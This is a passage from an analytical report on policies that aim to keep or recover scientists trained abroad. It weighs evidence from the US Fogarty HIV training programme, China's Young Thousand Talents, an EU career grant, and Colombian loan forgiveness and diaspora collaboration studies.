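The African papers still look cheaper, but by a factor of about six to twelve instead of 185. Even this comparison favours AITRP, because a US research grant pays for the research, whereas the $80,000 covers only training and someone else had to fund the African studies. Jacob and Lefgren's results for postdoctoral fellowships are probably a fairer match, since those also pay for training. Like a research grant, a fellowship led to about one extra paper, but it cost much less.

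Fry and Ganguli's broader argument still holds after these corrections. An extra dollar probably does more for a scientist in Lusaka, who may have no other funding, than for one in Boston, but the study doesn't show how much more.

### The obligation and the rest of the package

These results are the best evidence so far on s, the spillover to colleagues in the formula for net gain. By Fry and Ganguli's estimates, a returnee wrote 1.2 papers a year and added about 0.5 more through colleagues. An extra year at home would therefore increase research there unless the scientist would have contributed more than about 1.7 papers that year from abroad, which would be a lot at this stage of a career.

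The study does not estimate Y, the extra years at home that the obligation caused. Fry and Ganguli compared institutions that received a returnee with institutions that did not. They had no group of trainees who received the same training and re-entry money without an obligation to return. Trainees may have gone home because they had signed an agreement or their visa ran out. They may equally have gone because a funded project was waiting or the US university had chosen people with jobs and families in Kampala.

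The same is true of the gains for colleagues. A scientist who came home with research money and a US mentor, to an institution that already had an American partner, had advantages that an LPDP graduate returning to Indonesia under a bond may lack. Applying the estimate of 2.7 papers to a bond without those advantages would be a mistake.

The programme's history might allow a better test. The US universities encouraged return in several ways. If some required signed agreements while others relied on expectation and re-entry grants, researchers could compare return rates between the two groups for trainees from the same country. Fry and Ganguli have already used the universities' records of names and graduation dates. The comparison would still be open to doubt if universities required agreements only where they expected trainees not to return.

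An experiment could better isolate the effect of money. Lyons proposes giving about $2,100 each to randomly chosen qualified applicants in poorer countries, either as research money or as a teaching assistant's time. She cites a survey at a South African university in which academics spent more than half their working hours on teaching and a quarter or less on research. Her proposal is not aimed at returnees, but a funder could run the same trial with scientists who had just come home. If a small grant raised their output substantially, re-entry funding would account for much of the effect now credited to the whole package.

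Some evidence suggests that working on funded research can build capacity without training abroad. Lyons describes a 2025 working paper in which Caroline Fry and Michael Blomfield found that African scientists who worked on government-funded clinical trials were more likely to work on other trials afterwards. The effect came from those with no previous trial experience.

### Fogarty in 2025 and 2026

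In 2012 Fogarty merged AITRP with another training scheme to form the HIV Research Training Program, which concentrates on building particular areas of research at institutions in poorer countries.

The White House then proposed eliminating Fogarty, the parent organisation, for the 2026 fiscal year, according to *Senate appropriators advance spending bill rejecting White House cuts to medical research* from GHTC, a coalition that campaigns for global health research. Senate appropriators rejected the proposal and kept Fogarty's funding flat. The bill that the House and Senate negotiated gave it $95 million, the same as in 2025, according to *Global Health Funding in the FY 2026 Labor, Health and Human Services* from the health policy organisation KFF. *The Latest from Washington*, from the American Society of Tropical Medicine and Hygiene, lists the same level of funding among the final outcomes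 for the year.

The Fogarty International Center was still operating in mid-2026. Steven Schiff became its director on 4 June (Eydis, 2026, *NIH appoints neurosurgeon as international research chief*), and the July and August issue of its newsletter, *Global Health Matters* (2026), featured research on HIV treatment.

HIV training may not have continued as before, even though Fogarty's budget held steady. KFF notes that NIH, not Congress, decides how much to spend on global HIV research. Kim (2026), in *Under Trump, NIH funding disruptions have evolved. Here's what the numbers show*, reports that experts think the disruption at NIH is deeper than its steady total budget suggests. In March 2026 the HIV prevention group AVAC warned about cuts to US-supported HIV research abroad in *The Benefits To Americans Of US-Supported International HIV Research* (2026). National bonds do not expose African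 institutions to this risk, because a government can keep requiring its scholars to return for as long as it likes, while US re-entry grants depend on a budget that Kenya and Uganda have no say in.

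## China's Young Thousand Talents programme

China uses its own budget to pay its scientists to return, so no foreign government can cut off the money. From 2011, its Young Thousand Talents programme offered early-career scientists abroad a cash payment, research funding and a full-time post in China. It was the youth branch of the Thousand Talents Plan, which began in 2008 and targeted more senior people.

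The programme makes a useful comparison for bonds, because it paid people for coming back and imposed no duty for earlier training.

### The offer

Applicants had to be under 40, work in natural science or engineering, and have a degree or at least three years' research experience from a leading foreign university. Successful applicants received 500,000 yuan (about $75,000) for themselves and could apply for another 1 to 3 million yuan (about $154,000 to $460,000) for research, according to *Bootstrapping Science?* (Ash, Cai and colleagues, 2022). The personal payment was tax-free, according to *China's Young Thousand Talents fails to attract 'top' scientists* (Times Higher Education). Local governments usually matched the central government's money (Jia and Fleisher, 2020, *Economic Incentives and the Quality of Return Migrant Scholars*).

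Candidates needed a future employer to receive the programme's support. A Chinese university or institute applied for the candidate, experts reviewed the application and interviewed the strongest candidates, and a government office made the final choice. An Indonesian scientist who returns home under LPDP's bond has no such assurance of a job.

Ash and colleagues count 16,190 applications between 2011 and 2017. The government selected 3,589 people, and 3,083 of them (86%) took up their posts. This share is a poor measure of how persuasive the money was, because everyone selected had already applied to come back. It may also be slightly too low, because the team counted anyone who worked somewhere other than the listed institution as not having joined, which could include people who returned to a different Chinese university.

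The average recruit was nearly 35 and had finished a PhD five and a half years earlier. About 39% had earned that PhD in China and then gone abroad, usually as postdocs, so the programme also brought back many people trained at Chinese universities.

An award with research funding was worth between $229,000 and $535,000, excluding any local money, or roughly two to four and a half times what Chile paid for a four-year doctorate abroad. Most of China's money went into the returning scientist's laboratory, whereas Chile's paid for the student's training and left nothing for research after the return.

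In the formula for net gain, a bond mainly raises Y, the extra years at home. Start-up money can also raise q and s, the research that the scientist and nearby colleagues do in each of those years. Scientists who would lose a lot by moving can decline an offer, and they are often the ones who can contribute most from abroad. But the government also pays the full amount for scientists who would have come home anyway.

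### Who accepted and who refused

*Has China's Young Thousand Talents program been successful* (Shi, Liu and Wang, 2023) compares 339 scientists from the first four rounds who accepted an offer with 73 who refused and stayed abroad. The table gives their position before the move, as reported in *Evaluating the Success of China's "Young Thousand Talents" STEM Recruitment Program*, a summary by SCCEI, a Stanford University research centre.

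| Before the move | Accepted | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Papers a year | 2.39 | 2.93 |
| Had a faculty post abroad | 14% | 89% |
| Research grants a year (2010 dollars) | $4,439 | $30,365 |
| Rank by output among early-career scientists in the US with Chinese surnames | Top 15% | Top 10% |

The people who accepted had published 18% fewer papers a year than those who refused, a modest gap. The two groups differed much more in independence. Nearly all the people who refused already had faculty posts, while most of those who accepted were working in someone else's laboratory with almost no grant money of their own.

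Critics took the refusals to mean that the programme had failed to attract the best people. That is true, but the table probably understates the problem, because the 73 were at least interested enough to apply, and many of the strongest Chinese scientists abroad presumably never did.

But the best scientists abroad may not add the most by coming home. A professor with a funded laboratory in California can take on Chinese students and write papers with Chinese colleagues without moving. A postdoc in the same building has no students or budget to share, so China loses little of her contribution from abroad when she returns, and it gains a new research group. The refusals would matter more if China needed a few eminent people to set the direction of a field.

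### Output after return

Shi and colleagues matched each returnee with a scientist who had a similar education and early record but had stayed in academia abroad. The returnees published 27% more papers than their matches, and the gain held in high-impact journals. They had slightly fewer first-authored papers but 2.4 times as many last-authored ones, which suggests they had moved from working on other people's projects to leading their own.

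This is the opposite of the Fulbright result for poorer countries, where fellows led far fewer papers than their matches. The two groups differ in important ways, since the Fulbright sample had no Chinese fellows and the Young Thousand Talents recruits had already done several years of postdoctoral research. Still, the contrast fits the view that going home damages a research career mainly when there is no money for research there.

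When Shi and colleagues adjusted for grants and team size, the returnees' advantage in last-authored papers fell from 2.4 times to 1.4 times. About 70% of the extra papers were therefore associated with more funding and staff. Yanbo Wang, a co-author, told Axios that the recruits had lacked the chance to lead a group in the United States or Europe (*China talent program increased young scientists' productivity, study says*).

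Adjusting for money and students may also remove some of the effect of ability, because good scientists attract both. Matching, by contrast, may leave some of that effect in. The expert panels interviewed candidates and could see promise that a publication list does not show, so the recruits may have been better than their matches from the start.

The gains were largest in chemistry, the life sciences and engineering, where a start-up grant buys the most, and did not appear in mathematics or theoretical physics. This suggests that the funding contributed to the gains, because if the panels had simply picked people who were about to do well, the mathematicians should have gained too.

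Ash and colleagues found a weaker effect on total output. They matched recruits from 2011 to 2013 with scientists who had Chinese surnames, similar careers and research experience abroad. The recruits' output dropped for about three years after the move, as expected for people setting up a laboratory, then rose to about 13.5% above that of their matches in years four to six. The drop and the later gain roughly cancelled out over the whole period.

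The studies may disagree partly because they used different comparison groups. Shi and colleagues used people who had remained abroad. Ash and colleagues required only that people had worked abroad, so some may have returned to China with other funding. That would make Ash and colleagues' estimate closer to the effect of the award itself, and Shi and colleagues' closer to the combined effect of the award and the move.

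A third comparison is less favourable to the programme. In a study reported by Times Higher Education, Chinese academics at research-intensive US universities published in more prestigious journals and drew more citations than returnees from the programme's 2011 and 2012 rounds, but the differences were small.

The 27% figure is therefore uncertain, but the shift towards leading research is well supported, because Ash and colleagues also found that recruits published more as last author, with junior co-authors. This shift matters more for research capacity than the total number of papers, since a scientist who leads a group also trains the people in it.

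### Effects on colleagues

Yang, Cai and Li (2022) studied 1,006 scientists in China's State Key Laboratories and found that recruiting young returnees increased the number of highly cited articles their colleagues published. International collaboration did not explain the increase, so the returnees do not appear to have helped by bringing colleagues into foreign research teams, as African scientists who returned from HIV training in the United States seem to have done.

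One plausible reason is that scientists in leading Chinese laboratories already had foreign partners, so they had the least need for a returning colleague's introductions. Ten institutions, led by the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Tsinghua University and Zhejiang University, took 54% of the programme's recruits. In Africa, by contrast, the colleagues who gained were those with no existing ties to top institutions.

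New recruits may also reduce their colleagues' output. Jia and Fleisher examined mathematics departments at seven members of the C9 League, a group of nine elite Chinese universities. Mathematicians hired before the programme began had about 15% lower output in departments that received recruits than in those that did not. The recruits and existing staff rarely wrote papers together. Mathematicians have no laboratory to share, and a newcomer who works on the same problems may simply be a competitor. Jia and Fleisher cite earlier research showing that American mathematicians published less after Soviet mathematicians in the same areas arrived in the 1990s.

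The 15% figure is unreliable, however, because only two of the seven departments had no recruits before 2016. Those two, at Harbin Institute of Technology and Xi'an Jiaotong University, are also in poorer regions than the other five. Any other change at either department could have produced much of the gap.

Ash and colleagues covered all the programme's fields, but their estimate of how recruits affect existing staff has changed between versions. Draca, Ash and colleagues (2021), in an early account of *Bootstrapping Science?*, reported that existing staff produced about 2% less research after a recruit arrived. By July 2022 the team had found a gain for colleagues. Ash, Cai and colleagues (2024), in a later presentation of the same work, put the gain at about 0.1 extra papers per colleague per year, an increase of 2 to 3%.

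The latest estimate looks the most reliable. It stays positive when the comparison group is changed, or when small departments or the Chinese Academy of Sciences are left out. But it is small, and there was no gain in citations. The share of colleagues' papers in the top 10% of journals fell slightly.

The team estimates that a typical department has about 40 scholars, so a gain of 0.1 papers each adds up to four papers a year. Much of that gain comes from counting coauthored papers more than once, as in the African study. When Ash and colleagues divided each paper among its authors, the gain per colleague fell to about 0.02 papers, or less than one paper a year for the whole department.

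Almost all of the gain came from recruits with foreign doctorates, while colleagues of recruits with Chinese doctorates gained almost nothing, although the awards were the same. The share of colleagues' papers with grant funding also did not rise after a recruit arrived. Both results suggest that colleagues benefited from the recruit's knowledge, and that the start-up money did little for anyone outside the recruit's own group.

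### Ten thousand returning scientists

Ru, Tang and colleagues (2026) report much larger benefits, but for a wider group. They counted every scientist with a Chinese name who published in a set of highly selective journals and whose affiliation moved from overseas to China, whether or not a programme had paid for the move. According to SCCEI's summary of the study, *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*, the annual number of returnees rose from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022, for a total of nearly 10,000. The 3,083 Young Thousand Talents recruits up to 2017 make up at most about a third of them.

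To see what a returnee adds, the team looked at scientists in China who already had co-authors abroad and then worked with a returnee for the first time. This avoids crediting the returnee with the benefits of a first foreign contact. The scientists' citation-based score for research quality rose by about 8% in the year of the first joint paper and was about 15% higher three years later.

Ru and colleagues also found that, at a typical institution, one more returnee was associated with a 17% gain in research quality among scientists who had never worked with a returnee or a foreign co-author. It seems more likely that returnees choose institutions that are already improving than that sharing a campus with a returnee helps a scientist as much as writing papers with one.

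Suppose two universities both score 100 for research quality. The first has a new science park and a growing budget, and would reach 130 in five years with or without a returning scientist. The second would reach 110. A returning chemist with offers from both will probably pick the first. Five years later, her university is 20 points ahead, and a simple comparison would attribute the whole gap to her. Ru and colleagues adjusted for how strong each institution was at the start, but that does not help here because both started at 100. The adjustment has to cover how fast each one was growing.

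The same problem affects the 15%, though probably less. A scientist whose work is improving is more likely to attract a returnee as a co-author. The joint paper may also itself raise the score in the first year, but a single paper is less likely to explain a gain that keeps growing.

Ru and colleagues found that returning chemists outperformed similar scientists who stayed in the United States, but returning life scientists fell behind their counterparts. Shi and colleagues had found that life scientists were among those who gained most from the Young Thousand Talents programme. Both findings could be right, because Ru and colleagues included people who returned without a start-up grant and looked only at elite journals. Life scientists might well do worse than those who stayed if they return with little money, but publish more if they have 3 million yuan and a team of students.

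### China's growing research budget

China's science was growing quickly with or without this programme. It used less than 0.5% of the country's academic research and development budget, according to Physics World's *Participants of China's Young Thousand Talents programme see productivity boost*. *Returning Scientists and the Emergence of Chinese Science System* (2019) lists several other national schemes, including one for researchers under 38 that supported 2,398 people. RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, also describes Chinese cities competing to recruit scientists with their own programmes.

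These influences are hard to separate, as hiring in mathematics departments shows. The share of new staff with doctorates from the world's top 50 departments outside China rose from 5.8% in 2000–2010 to 16.2% in 2011–2017. Almost all of the increase came from the C9 universities, which received most of the awards, and it remained after adjustment for economic growth and research funding. This is fairly good evidence that the money attracted people.

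The case is weaker by another measure. New mathematicians at the two C9 departments without recruits also arrived with better publication records than their predecessors, and the improvement was far greater than at the five departments with recruits. Something other than the programme was making Chinese universities more attractive or more selective.

The programme's effect is hard to see at the national level. Ash and colleagues concluded in 2024 that it had helped strong departments grow but had not changed the existing trend in Chinese science. Wang told Inside Higher Ed that the programme was unlikely to transform China's research in the near future. Most Chinese scientists and engineers with US doctorates still remain in the United States, although their five-year stay rate has fallen from over 90% to about 83%. Udesky (2026) reported in *The number of China's elite scientists who have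 been trained abroad is falling* that most of China's elite researchers have never left China.

The awards may still have been good value, because a programme that uses so little of the budget could succeed without visibly changing national totals. To find out, researchers would need to know what happened to the people behind the roughly 12,600 unsuccessful applications, but the government published only the names of winners. Ash and colleagues suggest using the age limit instead, by comparing scientists who were 39 when a round opened with those who had just turned 40. If more of the 39-year-olds ended up in China, the programme probably explains the difference.

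China's growing research budget also limits what other countries can learn from the results. A start-up grant lasts a few years. When it ran out, a scientist in China could apply for other grants, which were becoming more plentiful, and recruit from a very large pool of science students. In a country with a flat research budget, a laboratory set up with the same award might close when the grant ends.

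### US security concerns

The US government treated the wider Thousand Talents Plan as a possible channel for espionage and intellectual property theft. Its main concern was that the plan often let senior scientists keep their American posts while also working in China. The Justice Department prosecuted scientists under its China Initiative, but several cases collapsed, and the department ended the initiative after allegations of racial profiling.

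The youth programme carried less of this risk because it required full-time work in China, so a scientist who resigned from a US university to join had only one employer to answer to. Wang, who makes this argument, co-wrote the most favourable study and may be inclined to defend the programme, but the distinction is real. Some concern remains because scientists can still take confidential work with them when they leave.

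Because of the dispute, China renamed the plan in 2019 and stopped publishing the names of successful applicants, so studies of the programme rest on people selected before then. US policy may also have sent some scientists home. Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026) attributes recent returns partly to a more hostile American foreign policy and partly to larger research budgets in China. Some of the returnees Ru and colleagues counted in later years may therefore have returned as much to leave the United States as to work in China. This is less of a problem for the study by Shi and colleagues, whose recruits won their awards between 2011 and 2013.

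Some American analysts do not regard these returns as a loss to the United States. Hannas, Chang and Chou, in *Gao Huajian and the China Talent Returnee Question*, argue that China may not benefit most from having scientists return, because it has other ways to benefit from those who work abroad. This is most plausible for senior scientists with large foreign laboratories, and much less plausible for the postdocs who made up most of the programme's recruits.

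### A European career grant

Europe has tried a similar idea with weaker results. The European Union's Marie Curie Career Integration Grant aimed to reduce the loss of researchers to other parts of the world by helping experienced scientists settle in a member or associated country. Seeber and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of public funding on long-term relocation of experienced researchers*, used CVs and publication records to follow people who applied from 2011 to 2013. Winners had a 9.4% higher chance than unsuccessful applicants of staying long term at their host institution, and an 8.2% higher chance of staying in the country.

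The European grant made the most difference to people with few alternatives, such as those without a tenured post and those who went to lower-ranked institutions. This matches the Chinese pattern, in which scientists without their own laboratories accepted offers and established scientists refused them. But the European grant also did more for people moving to a country other than their own, so the 8.2% may be too high for a government that wants its own scientists back. Winners were no more productive than unsuccessful applicants and no more likely to get tenure.

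Committees chose the winners on merit, so even these small effects may be partly due to the winners' merit rather than the grant. *Does a career grant actually stop brain drain?* (2026), a blog post about the study, raises this objection and calls for a funder to run a randomised trial.

China's programme may have worked better because it was more generous, since a personal payment, a laboratory and a post change someone's prospects much more than a grant alone. But the European study also used a stricter comparison. Its unsuccessful applicants had all wanted to make the same move, while Shi and colleagues compared returnees with people who had stayed abroad and may never have considered leaving. If China released the names of its unsuccessful applicants, the same comparison might shrink the estimated benefits of its programme too.

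## Colombian scientists abroad and other diaspora networks

While China and the European Union paid scientists to move, Colombia's science ministry, MinCiencias, will cancel the student debt of Colombian scientists who never return, provided they do research with Colombian colleagues from abroad. Colombia also keeps detailed records of its scientists' careers, which researchers have used to estimate what those abroad do for colleagues at home. These contributions are part of d, the contribution from a distance, in the formula for net gain.

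### Forgivable loans

Colombia lends doctoral students money and later forgives some or all of the debt. MinCiencias' *Documento de preguntas y respuestas* explains that the constitution bars the state from making gifts to private individuals, so scholars must give something in return.

The terms used to favour people who came back and worked in research. In its *Reglamento de condonación* (2016) for that year's doctorates abroad, Colciencias, the ministry's predecessor, offered to forgive 25% of the loan if scholars finished the degree and returned. Another 25% depended on working for a Colombian organisation in the national science system, for 18 months after up to two years of funding or 36 months after a longer award. The remaining 50% required research results, such as three journal articles or a technology company. Scholars who stayed abroad could apparently earn that 50% through joint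 work with Colombian research groups, although another clause required them to return to have any of the loan forgiven.

By 2021 the ministry had dropped the work requirement and set out two routes:

| | Scholars who return | Scholars who stay abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Forgiven for the degree | 80% | 50% |
| Forgiven for research outputs | Up to 20% | Up to 50% |
| Outputs must be joint with a Colombian institution | No | Yes |
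| Time allowed after funding ends | 42 or 60 months | 36 months |

Scholars with more than two years of funding need two outputs, and three journal articles together count as one output. According to MinCiencias' *Preguntas frecuentes sobre productos de condonación* (2021), scholars abroad need a Colombian institution to certify that it developed the work jointly with them. A co-author at a Colombian university is not enough. Scholars abroad who submit no outputs must repay everything, but those whose outputs are rejected by the evaluators still keep the 50% forgiveness for the degree.

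Suppose a chemist borrows 300 million pesos for a four-year doctorate in Canada. If she comes home and works in a bank, the ministry forgives 240 million and she owes the other 60 million. If she stays in Toronto, she owes nothing if she has two joint outputs accepted, but all 300 million if she submits nothing. The ministry therefore asks for more research from people abroad than from those who return. It also sets no minimum stay for the return route and only requires proof that the scholar entered Colombia and spent some time there.

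Under the 2016 terms, the banker would have owed 225 million pesos, assuming her bank was not part of the science system. Borrowers had up to 15 years to repay, with interest equal to inflation. Even that debt was lenient compared with the Thai civil-service scholarship, which requires triple repayment.

Colombians who hold a joint award from the ministry and Fulbright are an exception. The ministry does not require them to return, but the US home-residency requirement still applies to them.

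Colfuturo, a foundation that lends up to $50,000 for master's and doctoral degrees abroad, has tied forgiveness more closely to living in Colombia. In 2021, it forgave 40% of the loan for graduates in most subjects who came back for three years, and 20% for graduates in business administration and law. It forgave another 20% for those with a full-time government job or a teaching or research post at an educational institution, and a further 20% for those working outside the Bogotá area. A biologist teaching at a university in Cali, for example, could have had the maximum of 80% forgiven.

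Graduates can delay their return. Colfuturo's *Información sobre condonación de trabajos de interés para Colombia* gives them 72 months after their studies to complete 36 months in the country. It also describes a case-by-case exception for people whose work abroad has a demonstrable effect in Colombia. They must have done that work for at least as long as the required stay and explain why they could not have achieved the same results by returning.

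The reward for returning has shrunk. Gustavo Petro's government ended the state's partnership with Colfuturo in late 2025, and graduates can now convert only 25% of their loan into a scholarship (Colfuturo, 2026). On a $50,000 loan, the maximum reward has fallen from $40,000 to $12,500. Colfuturo's June 2026 rules still link forgiveness to a period of residence in Colombia.

In October 2026 the new government of Abelardo de la Espriella restored the funding, according to El Espectador's *Gobierno reactiva alianza con Colfuturo y anuncia inversión de COP 82.000 millones* (2026). The agreement provides $25 million for the 2026 and 2027 cohorts (Becerra Silva, *Gobierno reactivó alianza con Colfuturo y proyecta 3.000 becas de posgrado*, 2026). It also changes loan forgiveness in ways meant to help graduates find jobs.

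### Four groups of scientists

Ito, Chavarro and colleagues (2024), in *From drains to bridges*, studied whether Colombians with foreign doctorates help colleagues who never left the country collaborate with foreign scientists. They combined CvLAC, the government's database of researchers' CVs, with lists of scholarship holders and OpenAlex, an open database of publications. They added the scholarship lists because researchers abroad have less reason to keep their CvLAC entries up to date than those in Colombia, where funders and universities use the entries to award grants and promotions.

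The team began with 28,729 people and found 19,661 of them in OpenAlex. After they removed people whose movements were unclear or who had moved abroad only after a Colombian doctorate, 19,158 remained. This is the number given in the published version, *From drains to bridges* (2025), which covers 1990 to 2021. For the main analysis in the 2024 version, they also left out scientists who had never moved and had fewer than three papers. They sorted the remaining 15,101 into four groups:

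| Group | Definition | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Non-mobile | Did all their graduate study in Colombia and published only from Colombian institutions | 6,609 |
| Returnee | Took a doctorate abroad, then published only from Colombia | 3,866 |
| Intermittent | Took a doctorate abroad, then worked for at least a year in Colombia and at least a year abroad, or held posts in both | 3,581 |
| Diaspora | Took a doctorate abroad, then published only from other countries | 1,045 |

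The definition of "intermittent" is broad enough to include a physicist who spends two years as a postdoc in Germany after her doctorate, then works in Medellín for the rest of her career. Most people would say she had returned, and she would meet the terms of many return-service bonds. Results for this group are therefore weak evidence about people who travel back and forth.

### Publishing with foreign scientists

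Four in five non-mobile scientists had written at least one paper with a mobile scientist, meaning anyone in the other three groups. On average, they first did so about three years after their first publication.

Non-mobile scientists had about a 16% chance of publishing with a foreign scientist in years before their first paper with a mobile colleague, and about a 40% chance from the year of that paper onward. The 16% figure also includes scientists who never worked with a mobile colleague. Scientists with foreign contacts are more likely to gain others, so Ito and colleagues adjusted for earlier foreign co-authors, citations, team size, experience and gender. Adjusting for these reduced the gap from 24 to 12 percentage points.

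The team also compared each scientist with themselves over time, which removes the effect of lasting differences in talent or ambition. After a scientist's first paper with a mobile colleague, the number of their papers with foreign co-authors rose by about 7.5%, and the share of such papers in their output rose by about 5.5 percentage points.

Ito and colleagues concluded that diaspora and intermittent scientists were stronger links than returnees. The table shows how the share of papers with foreign co-authors changed as scientists worked with more people of each type. A coefficient of 0.10 means doubling the number of such collaborators goes with a rise of about seven percentage points in that share.

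| Type of collaborator | No adjustment | Adjusted for the scientist's record | Same scientist at other times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returnee | 0.040 | 0.000 (not significant) | 0.017 |
| Intermittent | 0.098 | 0.024 | 0.039 |
| Diaspora | 0.166 | 0.049 | 0.028 (not significant) |

(The last column gives the estimates for social sciences and humanities. Those for science and engineering were not significantly different.)

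The result for intermittent scientists is the most consistent, as their coefficient is larger than the returnees' in every column. The diaspora's lead over the other groups disappears in the last column, where the diaspora estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero or from the returnees' estimate. The data included few diaspora scientists, so the true effect could still be large.

The abstract of the 2024 version suggested that diaspora and intermittent scientists had the largest effects. The abstract of the published article is more cautious, saying only that both returnees and the diaspora connect local and foreign scientists. *From brain drain to brain bridges*, the research team's summary for the United Nations University, still calls diaspora and intermittent scientists "more powerful mediators than returnees".

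### Removing the go-between

A mobile scientist might introduce two people who then work together without her, or she might be the only reason they appear on the same paper. The difference matters for research capacity because, in the second case, the foreign tie ends when she loses interest.

Take three scientists. Ana has spent her whole career in Bogotá, Luis took a doctorate in Canada and stayed there, and Claire is his Canadian colleague. In the first year, all three write two papers together. The second year could then go in either of two ways:

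| | Ana's papers with a foreign co-author | The same, without papers that include Luis |
|---|---|---|
| Year one: two papers by all three | 2 | 0 |
| Year two, if Ana still depends on Luis: one paper by all three | 1 | 0 |
| Year two, if Ana and Claire also work on their own: one paper by all three, one by Ana and Claire | 2 | 1 |

Only the second column can show whether Ana has a tie of her own, because the first is above zero in both versions of year two. Ito and colleagues ran this test on the whole sample, using a difference-in-differences design to compare scientists who began working with a mobile colleague to those who never did.

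With all papers included, the first group had about 20% more foreign co-authored papers in the year of the first collaboration. The gain was smaller in each of the next five years. It lasted three or four years for people who worked with at least three mobile scientists, but was no longer statistically significant after the first year for those who worked with only one or two.

When Ito and colleagues excluded every paper that included a mobile scientist, the estimates dropped and none was significant, even for people with many mobile collaborators. By contrast, the gains for colleagues of African HIV researchers remained when papers written with the returnee were excluded. Ito and colleagues say their result is consistent with a South African study by Müller, Cowan and Barnard, in which scientists often made foreign connections through papers that also included the colleague who linked them.

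The test probably overstates the dependence somewhat. If Ana, Luis and Claire write every paper together because they get on well, Ana and Claire may have a strong working relationship that never appears in the second column. A better test of whether their tie depends on Luis would be to see if they keep publishing together after he retires or changes fields.

The comparison group is also imperfect. Two years into their careers, scientists who were about to work with a mobile colleague had published 1.8 papers on average, while those in the comparison group had published 2.9. The two groups did have similar trends in foreign papers beforehand, which is reassuring.

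### The case against strict return rules

Ito and colleagues argue that a scientist who stays abroad is not necessarily a loss, and that strict return rules may backfire by breaking valuable connections. They would give scholars more flexible ways to meet their obligations. Because these connections seem to need constant upkeep, they also want governments to pay for short visits home, joint projects between diaspora scientists and Colombian laboratories, and online platforms for working together.

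The evidence supports funding joint work. If Ana's link to Claire depends on Luis, a grant that keeps Luis involved should preserve that link. The case for relaxing return rules is weaker.

Scientists choose their collaborators, so an ambitious biologist in Cali may look for one partner at a Colombian university and another in Boston in the same year without the first leading her to the second. Comparing each scientist with herself at other times does not solve this problem, because ambition and opportunity change over a career. Ito and colleagues acknowledge this and say that any difference between the diaspora and returnees could come from the kind of people who work with each group.

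The estimates also describe links that already exist, whereas a return rule applies to every scholarship holder, including those who would go abroad and never work with a Colombian again. *Mobile Scientists and International Networks* is a useful guide to how common such people are. Scellato, Franzoni and Stephan surveyed researchers in four fields working in 16 countries, and about 40% of the foreign-born ones said they had kept research links with colleagues in their country of origin.

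Suppose that 40% of Colombians abroad keep such links and that every returnee works with local colleagues. For the two groups to contribute equally, a link to someone abroad would then have to add 2.5 times as much as a link to a returnee. It adds about four times as much in the unadjusted estimates above, and about 1.7 times as much in the comparison of the same scientist over time. With adjustment for the scientist's record, returnees add nothing. Which group contributes more therefore depends almost entirely on the method used.

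Foreign co-authors are also only one part of research capacity. A returnee can run a laboratory in Bogotá, supervise doctoral students and teach undergraduates, but the study did not measure these activities. Ito and colleagues leave to later work whether foreign connections make non-mobile scientists more productive. They also note that OpenAlex misses articles in local journals, where returnees might publish more of their work than the diaspora does.

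Finally, the loan terms may have produced some of the diaspora's ties to Colombia. Under the 2016 rules, a scholar abroad could reduce her debt by publishing with Colombians, and the terms were more generous by 2021. If that is why Luis started working with Ana, the study shows the benefits of a different obligation, one that requires joint research instead of living in Colombia. The study would not show that scholars contribute as much when they have no obligation.

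### Inventors and their home countries

Patent citations are another way to measure knowledge from abroad. Each patent lists earlier inventions it builds on, so researchers can see whether inventors at home cite emigrants more often than they cite other inventors abroad. Unlike co-authorship, citations can show links between people who have never worked together.

Kerr (2008), in *Ethnic Scientific Communities and International Technology Diffusion*, used inventors' names to estimate their ethnicity. He found that inventors abroad cited US inventors of their own ethnicity more often than other US inventors. An engineer in Bangalore, for example, was more likely to cite a patent by an Indian in California than a similar one by someone else. Knowledge seems to spread through ethnic ties, but the study doesn't show how much would have reached Bangalore if the inventor in California had returned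 to India.

When an inventor leaves India, people there lose a nearby colleague but gain a contact with access to knowledge abroad. In *Brain drain or brain bank?*, Agrawal, Kapur, McHale and Oettl (2011) used citations in Indian patents to estimate the strength of both effects. Being in the same country mattered more, so on average the emigration of inventors reduced the knowledge available to those who remained.

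Knowledge from the diaspora was, however, particularly valuable for the most important Indian inventions, those whose patents later drew the most citations. This supports the idea of a "brain bank", a store of knowledge abroad that people at home can draw on, but only for a minority of inventions. A country that wants a few major advances might therefore accept more emigration than one that wants steady improvement across many firms.

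The Indian study also weakens the case for treating a scientist abroad as equal to one at home. The Colombian study counted foreign co-authors, which gives people abroad an obvious advantage because they work alongside foreigners. The Indian study measured access to knowledge of any kind, and found that people nearby usually provided more of it than those abroad.

But India had many inventors for a returnee to work with. According to Batista and colleagues, 91% of Ethiopian-born people with PhDs live abroad. A specialist who returns to Addis Ababa may find nobody nearby in her field. For countries like Ethiopia, the diaspora may be the only realistic source of some kinds of expertise.

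### Paying for diaspora ties

Some organised schemes try to create these ties rather than leaving scientists to form them on their own. The Carnegie African Diaspora Fellowship Program, which the Carnegie Corporation of New York set up in 2013, has paid African-born academics at US and Canadian universities to spend 14 to 90 days at an African university. Fellows work with their hosts on research, new courses or graduate training. Argentina's RAICES has supported shorter visits by scientists who remain abroad, as well as permanent returns.

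A funder could estimate what such schemes add by comparing projects that narrowly won support with those that narrowly missed it, as the Chilean budget office did for scholarships. Counting visits or joint papers would not show this, because many fellows probably know their hosts already and might have worked with them anyway. The Colombian results suggest checking, several years after a visit, whether the visitor and the host still work together and whether the host has gained foreign collaborators who work with her without the visitor.

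Colombia's loan terms also amount to a diaspora scheme, with much stronger incentives than a paid visit. For someone who borrowed 300 million pesos, two accepted outputs with Colombian partners cancel the whole debt. But the incentive stops when the ministry forgives the loan, no more than three years after funding ends, while the ties seem to need continuing work. The rules also allow minor co-authorship on a paper with any number of authors, so a scholar in a hurry could meet them without building much of a partnership.

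MinCiencias could check whether scientists who qualified for loan forgiveness from abroad keep publishing with Colombians afterwards. It knows when each loan was forgiven, and MinCiencias (2023) reported 119 people with foreign doctorates in a single round of forgiveness. If these collaborations end soon after forgiveness, the loan terms paid for papers but didn't build lasting ties. If they continue, the terms helped to start lasting collaborations, and the ministry could reasonably prefer those terms to a rule that brings a scientist home to a job without research.

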